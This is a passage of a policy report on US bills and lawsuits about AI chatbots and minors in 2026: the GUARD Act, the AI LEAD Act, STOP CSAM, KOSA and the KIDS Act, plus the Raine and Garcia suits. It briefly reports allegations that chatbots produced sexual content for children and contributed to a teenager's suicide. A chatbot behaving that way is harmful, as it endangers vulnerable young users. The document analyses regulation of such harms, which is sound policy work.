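The bill's official print lists 20 sponsors, seven Republicans and 13 Democrats. They range from conservatives such as Mike Lee of Utah and Tom Cotton of Arkansas to liberals such as Chris Murphy of Connecticut and Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island. More than 60 outside groups backed the bill, according to The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which was one of them.

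The vote was unanimous, but some senators had reservations. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, voted yes and immediately asked for changes to the ban, citing a Texas school that teaches with AI. He had just introduced a rival bill built around parental controls. Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, also voted yes but had "questions and concerns" about the privacy and security of age checks.

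Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced a companion bill in the House, H.R. 8623, on the day of the vote. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026) copied the October wording that the Senate committee was discarding, so it would require age checks for every chatbot. Foushee seemed to want to go further than either text. She said in the Office of Representative Valerie Foushee's *Reps. Foushee, Moore Introduce Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Companion Chatbots* (2026) that people under 18 "should not be able to interact with AI chatbots".

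### Privacy and anonymity

EFF objects mainly that the amended bill still ties access to a person's real identity. Millions of Americans lack current government identification or an account at a major bank, and others may give up a service rather than hand over sensitive documents. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Medill News Service that age checks also threaten anonymous speech, such as a sensitive medical question. Her concern applies especially to companions, because people tell them things they would not say under their own names.

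Under the bill, a company may collect only the data it needs to check a user's age or comply with the law, must encrypt that data in transit, and may not sell or share it. These rules undercut NetChoice's claim that platforms would store everyone's information for the long term. However, a company may keep the data for as long as is reasonably necessary to "maintain compliance", so one that fears a lawsuit will want to keep it as proof that it checked users' ages.

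EFF also overstates how closely the checks are tied to identity. The bill's category of other reasonable methods could include a system that estimates age from a face or from behavior, as OpenAI's does, if it is accurate enough. Such a system lets adults avoid showing a document, but it will misjudge some people's ages, and an adult it mistakes for a teenager may still have to show identification.

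### Useful tools and the role of parents

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues in *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) that companions can serve young people as tutors, coaches or a way to practice social skills. It objects that the bill treats a 13-year-old and a 16-year-old alike and leaves parents no say. In another ITIF publication, *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) instead recommends parental controls, transparency and safeguards against documented harms.

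Hawley replied at the markup that companies could still offer chatbots to children for learning and leisure. His reply answers the objection about algebra but not EFF's example of an isolated teenager who practices conversation with an AI companion. The bill also gives companies a reason to exclude minors from borderline products, because they risk a large penalty for letting a minor use a companion but no penalty for excluding minors from a harmless tool.

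In their letter, the families criticized proposals that "place most of the burdens on kids and parents". The cases of Doe and the Raines support that criticism and are a good argument against relying on parents alone. They are a weaker argument for overruling a parent who knows what a companion is, has read the conversations and thinks the companion is helping.

### Free speech and the *Paxton* ruling

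For decades, courts treated mandatory online age checks as unconstitutional, according to *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots*, from CSMaP, a research center at New York University. That changed in June 2025, when the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. The decision upheld a Texas law that requires websites to verify users' ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors.

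The Court reasoned that minors have no constitutional right to such material, so a state may keep it from them by ordinary means such as checking ID. Adults have a right to see it but can be required to prove their age first. The Court treated this burden on adults as incidental and applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

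The GUARD Act's ban lacks the first step in that reasoning, because most of what a companion writes to a teenager is neither sexual nor otherwise unlawful. NetChoice argues that minors have a right to receive it, relying on *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. California had at least let parents buy the games for their children. The Court also dismissed the state's research because it showed correlation, not cause, and the studies on teenagers, companions and loneliness have the same weakness. The government would have better evidence this time, because chat logs record what the products wrote to children. But those logs come from a small number of cases, and the ban covers every minor and every companion.

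NetChoice also argues that the bill regulates content, because liability depends on a chatbot's tone and the emotional connection it creates. If a court agreed, it would normally apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to have a compelling interest and to use the least restrictive means of serving it. The bill's drafters seem to have expected this, since its findings call protecting children from companions "a compelling governmental interest". That declaration would not bind a court, which would also ask why parental consent or safer design would not be enough.

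The best reply is that a companion is a product, not a speaker. Thayer (2026), in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, argues that chatbots, unlike social media, are interactive services that respond to individual users and so have far weaker protection. Thayer, who works at the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, reads *Paxton* and other recent rulings as support for age checks. Courts have only begun to consider whether a chatbot's output is speech, but if they accept Thayer's distinction, NetChoice's victories against state age-check laws may have little bearing on the GUARD Act. Users also have rights, however. Ashkhen Kazaryan, a free-speech lawyer, told Nazzaro of The Hill that age checks burden any American who wants to talk to a chatbot, an objection that does not depend on whether the chatbot has rights.

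*Paxton* gives more support to the crime concerning sexual content than to the ban, because much of that material is unprotected when shown to minors. The crime of inducing a child to suicide or violence also looks easier to defend than the ban, since the First Amendment gives little protection to soliciting serious crimes, though suicide is not generally a crime. The committee added a clause that would keep the rest of the law in force if a court struck down any part, so the crimes and disclosure rules could survive without the ban.

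## Bills to let families sue, and where Congress stood in December 2026

The GUARD Act would leave enforcement to government lawyers, while Hawley and Durbin's other bills rely on the prospect of facing a jury. Hawley pointed out that parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car that injures their child, and asked why AI should be different (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025). "Big Tech will not reform on its own," Durbin said, but companies that face liability "will change their behavior" (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin, New Mexico Attorney General Demand Action to Protect Children Online*, 2026).

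Durbin was speaking in April 2026, after two juries had found against social media companies. A New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled users about safety and enabled the sexual exploitation of young people. A California jury found that Meta and Google had negligently designed addictive platforms, and the plaintiff won $6 million, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin Questions Witnesses During Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing On Protecting Kids Online*. Because both cases succeeded under existing law, opponents can also cite them to argue that no new law is needed.

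OpenAI and Character.AI both tightened their rules for minors in the autumn of 2025, while families were suing them and before any verdict. The threat of a trial probably contributed, but it's impossible to separate its effect from that of the other pressures they faced.

### Four obstacles between a family and a jury

A chatbot company has four main ways to keep a family's claim from a jury. One is to invoke a forced arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator, as Character.AI did with Doe's family.

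The company can also argue that a chatbot is a service, not a product. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer is liable for harm from a dangerous defect even if it was careful, whereas someone suing over a service usually has to prove negligence. The company can also argue that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's replies, or invoke Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online services from most liability for content that others provide.

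Character.AI used the product and speech defenses in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which Megan Garcia filed in a Florida federal court in October 2024. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) quotes the company's motion, which compared her claims to failed suits over music, films and video games. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let Garcia's claims of defective design and failure to warn proceed but did not decide whether the chatbot was a product, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*.

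Conway ruled that Character.AI could assert its users' First Amendment rights. But she was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech, as the National Law Review explains. The Tech Justice Law Project, which was on Garcia's side, said the ruling meant that the outputs are not protected. That overstates the ruling, because Conway was deciding only whether the case could continue, and Character.AI could have raised the defense again later.

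In January 2026 Character.AI, its two founders and Google agreed to settle with Garcia. They also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, ABC 17 News reported, but the terms were not immediately available. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case. A settlement can compensate a family, but it gives other families no verdict or appeal ruling to rely on.

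*Raine v. OpenAI* is still far from a jury trial. Adam's parents filed the suit in San Francisco in August 2025. *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) alleges strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death. OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service" in court filings. If a court agreed, that could defeat the strict liability claims, but a negligence claim does not usually depend on whether ChatGPT is a product. The National Law Review goes further and argues that the court's agreement would decide the matter.

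According to the same article, Section 230 is very unlikely to protect AI companies, because plaintiffs are suing over design features. A chatbot's reply also comes from the company's own model, which makes it hard to treat as someone else's content.

In February 2026 a California judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful death suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge was assigned (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). By late July there were about two dozen suits. Lawyers told the court to expect 50 or more, and the litigation could last years (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026).

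### The AI LEAD Act

Durbin and Hawley's AI LEAD Act would settle the product question by statute. Introduced on September 29, 2025, as S. 2937, it treats every AI system as a product and creates a federal right to sue. Under the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a developer is liable if a plaintiff shows that any of these caused the harm:

- failure to take reasonable care in the system's design;
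- failure to take reasonable care in providing instructions or warnings;
- failure of the system to match an express promise the developer made about it;
- a defect that made the system unreasonably dangerous when someone used or misused it in a foreseeable way.

The last ground is strict liability, which applies even if the developer "exercised all possible care". To win a claim of careless design, a plaintiff normally has to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. Matthew Raine's point that ChatGPT already shut down some political conversations would help him show this. Developers need not warn users about obvious risks, but the bill presumes that a risk is not obvious to anyone under 18. Harm includes emotional distress, so a child could have a claim without a physical injury.

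Individuals, classes of individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue in federal court, but only the US Attorney General could seek civil penalties. Plaintiffs would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. For a child, the four years would not begin before age 18. A business that uses another company's model would generally be liable only if it substantially modified or deliberately misused the model, or if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach.

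The bill also voids terms that waive users' rights, rule out a forum or unreasonably limit liability. This would probably void Character.AI's $100 cap on liability. The provision seems meant to cover arbitration clauses too, but it does not mention arbitration, and the Supreme Court generally enforces such clauses unless Congress has clearly overridden them.

The bill would leave two of the four obstacles in place. It does not mention Section 230, so companies could still try to use that law as a defense. The bill's findings say that it regulates products "without implicating expressive speech", but a court would decide that for itself. A claim about a filter that a child can click past is easier to separate from speech than a claim about the words a chatbot wrote.

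The new rules would apply to any suit filed after enactment, even if the harm came earlier. The National Law Review notes that this could raise due process and fairness concerns, since companies would face a standard that did not exist when they released their products. The Raines sued in 2025, so the bill would not automatically govern their case. In August 2026, PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed the bill as introduced, with no further progress.

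### The STOP CSAM Act

The STOP CSAM Act, also by Durbin and Hawley, would create an explicit exception to Section 230, but only for claims over child sexual abuse material and related crimes. Victims could sue an online service or app store that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly hosted such material, or that promoted or assisted child sexual exploitation. They could sue at any time and recover either their actual losses or $300,000. anoni.net's *The STOP CSAM Act in US defence bill negotiations and end-to-end encryption* (2026) describes these terms from a version published in June 2026.

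The bill would do little about most harm from chatbots. Federal law defines child sexual abuse material as visual, so a sexual text conversation with a child would not count. A company might be liable if its chatbot produced realistic abuse images, or if it recklessly stored images that users had uploaded. The provision on assisting exploitation is better suited to a platform used by an abuser than to a chatbot when no human offender is involved. The three parents who testified in 2025 described text conversations, which the bill would probably not have covered.

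Durbin and Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, have a much broader bill that would repeal Section 230 two years after enactment. It would first have to get through the Senate Commerce Committee.

### Roblox and the arbitration bill

The subcommittee's next investigation focused on Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, rather than on chatbots. On August 12, 2026, Hawley and Durbin wrote to the company about sexual abuse by people who met children there. They asked for records by August 31 and told Roblox to preserve its files, according to *Hawley, Durbin Launch Investigation into Child Sexual Abuse on Roblox* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2026). Roblox had reported 65,381 instances of suspected child sexual exploitation in 2025, more than double the 2024 figure, though better detection can also raise such numbers.

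Durbin's signature gave this letter more weight than Hawley's 2025 requests to the chatbot companies, because Grassley could issue a subpoena without a committee vote if Durbin agreed.

On November 16, the day before survivors and experts testified about Roblox, Hawley and Durbin introduced a bill to stop arbitration agreements signed before a dispute from applying when a minor is harmed online. The description of the bill in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) is not limited to sexual exploitation, so the bill may well cover children harmed by chatbots, though it would not help adults.

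Congress restricted forced arbitration in sexual assault cases in 2022. Myriam Gilles, a law professor at Northwestern University, testified that Roblox reads that law as covering only completed physical assaults, not online conduct or platforms. She called a right to sue that ends in secret arbitration "a right in name only". Roblox answered that its legal position on arbitration has no bearing on its safety record, and pointed to its age checks and chat restrictions. Those measures may protect children, but they do not justify forcing an injured child's claim into arbitration.

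### The case against wider liability

The AI LEAD Act's biggest problem is how broadly it defines AI. It covers software that helps make predictions or decisions using "algorithmic or computational methods", which could include an ordinary tax calculator, and its definition of harm includes financial loss. Strict liability, which makes developers pay for dangerous defects however careful they were, could also push companies to remove useful features. A company might stop its chatbot from discussing suicide with anyone, including adults who find such conversations helpful.

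The main objection to the STOP CSAM Act concerns encrypted messages, which the company carrying them cannot read. EFF fears that victims could sue a messaging service for recklessly hosting material it could not see, and that companies would weaken encryption to protect themselves. Under the bill, using encryption cannot by itself be the basis for liability. Companies would also have a defense if removing material would compromise encryption, but they would have to prove that defense after being sued, which a small service might not be able to afford.

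Durbin tells AI companies to "keep innovating, but do it responsibly". The Transparency Coalition, which supports the AI LEAD Act, notes in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies* that product liability has long covered everything from car brakes to aspirin. This history is a good reply to the claim that liability will stop innovation, but it doesn't justify the bill's wide definition of AI. The bill also wouldn't make these cases easy to win. The Raines would still have to prove that ChatGPT caused Adam's death, which OpenAI disputes.

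### The House package and the Senate Commerce bills

The House took a different approach in the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, which it passed 267 to 117 on June 29, 2026. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general would enforce the package, which leaves Section 230 unchanged, according to Bernard (2026), in *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children’s Online Safety Legislation Passes the House*.

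Its chatbot rules apply when chatbots engage with minors. A chatbot would have to say at the start, and when asked, that it is not a real person, and it could not claim to be a licensed professional. It would also have to provide crisis hotline details and suggest a break after three hours. Providers would need policies on violent threats, sexual exploitation, drugs and gambling, but not on self-harm. The hotline rule would have changed little for Adam Raine, since ChatGPT had already shown him those details.

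The Senate's Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) would impose a duty of care, requiring platforms to take reasonable care to design their features to prevent foreseeable harm to minors. The House package expressly imposes no such duty, as EDUCAUSE's *House Passes Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act* (2026) explains. KOSA's lead sponsors, Blackburn and Blumenthal, called the House bill "a pale imitation of Big Tech accountability" in *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act* (2026), published by Senator Marsha Blackburn's office.

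The two chambers also disagree about preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. The House text preserves state laws that give more protection, but Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, said its wording would have blocked the landmark social media cases in California. Frank Pallone, the New Jersey Democrat who helped negotiate the text, said it was written to let states pass and enforce stronger laws, according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety*. Both could be right if the text protects stronger state statutes but leaves it unclear whether ordinary negligence suits can go ahead. That uncertainty would matter to families like the Raines, who are suing under state law.

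On August 5 the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved KOSA (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). It was one of four children's online safety bills the committee advanced that day, a group that included measures on chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Ted Cruz, the committee's chair, had said in May he would bring up his own chatbot bill, but it is unclear whether the committee adopted his version. Two more bipartisan chatbot bills had appeared in the Senate over the summer, one from John Curtis and Adam Schiff and another from Andy Kim and Jon Husted.

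The table compares the GUARD Act with the House package and Cruz's bill. Its description of Cruz's bill comes from the Miami Herald's May article, *Chatbot bills look to address safety fears as midterms loom* (2026).

| | GUARD Act | KIDS Act | Cruz's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main approach | Ban on AI companions for minors; crimes for certain sexual content and for inducing self-harm or violence | Disclosures, crisis information, break reminders and safety policies | Tools for parents to control their child's use |
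| Chatbots covered | Companions for the ban; most chatbots for other rules | Chatbots engaging with minors | Companions and other chatbots, with exceptions such as customer service and education |
| Targeted advertising to minors | No ban | Banned in a separate part of the package | Banned |

### Where the bills stood in early December 2026

| Bill | Obstacle to lawsuits it addresses | Latest known position |
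|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | None | Reported to the Senate in May 2026; no floor vote reported |
| AI LEAD Act | The service argument; terms that limit users' rights | Awaiting action in the Judiciary Committee as of August 2026 |
| STOP CSAM Act | Section 230, for child sexual abuse material and exploitation | Approved in committee in June 2025; in a proposed amendment to the defense bill |
| Arbitration bill | Forced arbitration | Introduced November 16, 2026 |
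| KIDS Act | None | Passed by the House in June 2026; no Senate vote reported |
| KOSA | None | Approved by the Senate Commerce Committee in August 2026; no floor vote reported |

The STOP CSAM Act had the clearest chance of passing before the end of the year. In July, Hawley announced in his office's *Hawley Negotiates Inclusion of STOP CSAM Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) that the act had been added to the text of the Senate's annual defense bill. Specifically, it was in a manager's amendment, a bundle of changes proposed by the senators in charge of the bill. The House had passed its own defense bill without the right to sue.

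As of December 5, negotiators had not published the defense bill's final text, so people outside the talks could not tell whether it still included the STOP CSAM Act. Mullin (2026) wrote in *Congress Could Put Encrypted Messaging at Risk in Next Week’s Defense Vote* that a vote was likely the following week. Mullin, who works for EFF, objected that including the act in a defense bill would sharply limit debate and changes. More than 100 groups that work against child exploitation and trafficking had urged congressional leaders to keep it in.

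Congress has found it easier to pass measures that do not expose technology companies to new lawsuits. It approved a Hawley measure that provides for 200 more law enforcement officers to find and rescue trafficked children, according to his office's *Hawley Measure to Fight Child Trafficking Passes House, Heads to President’s Desk*. At the GUARD Act's markup, Durbin complained that technology companies consistently stopped the committee's bills on the Senate floor.

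Any bill that has not passed both chambers when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse. Its sponsors can reintroduce it, but committee approval does not carry over, so the committee would have to vote again even on the GUARD Act, which it approved 22–0. Durbin is retiring in January, so the AI LEAD Act, the STOP CSAM Act and the arbitration bill will each need a new lead Democrat. Blumenthal, the lead Democrat on the GUARD Act, is staying in the Senate.
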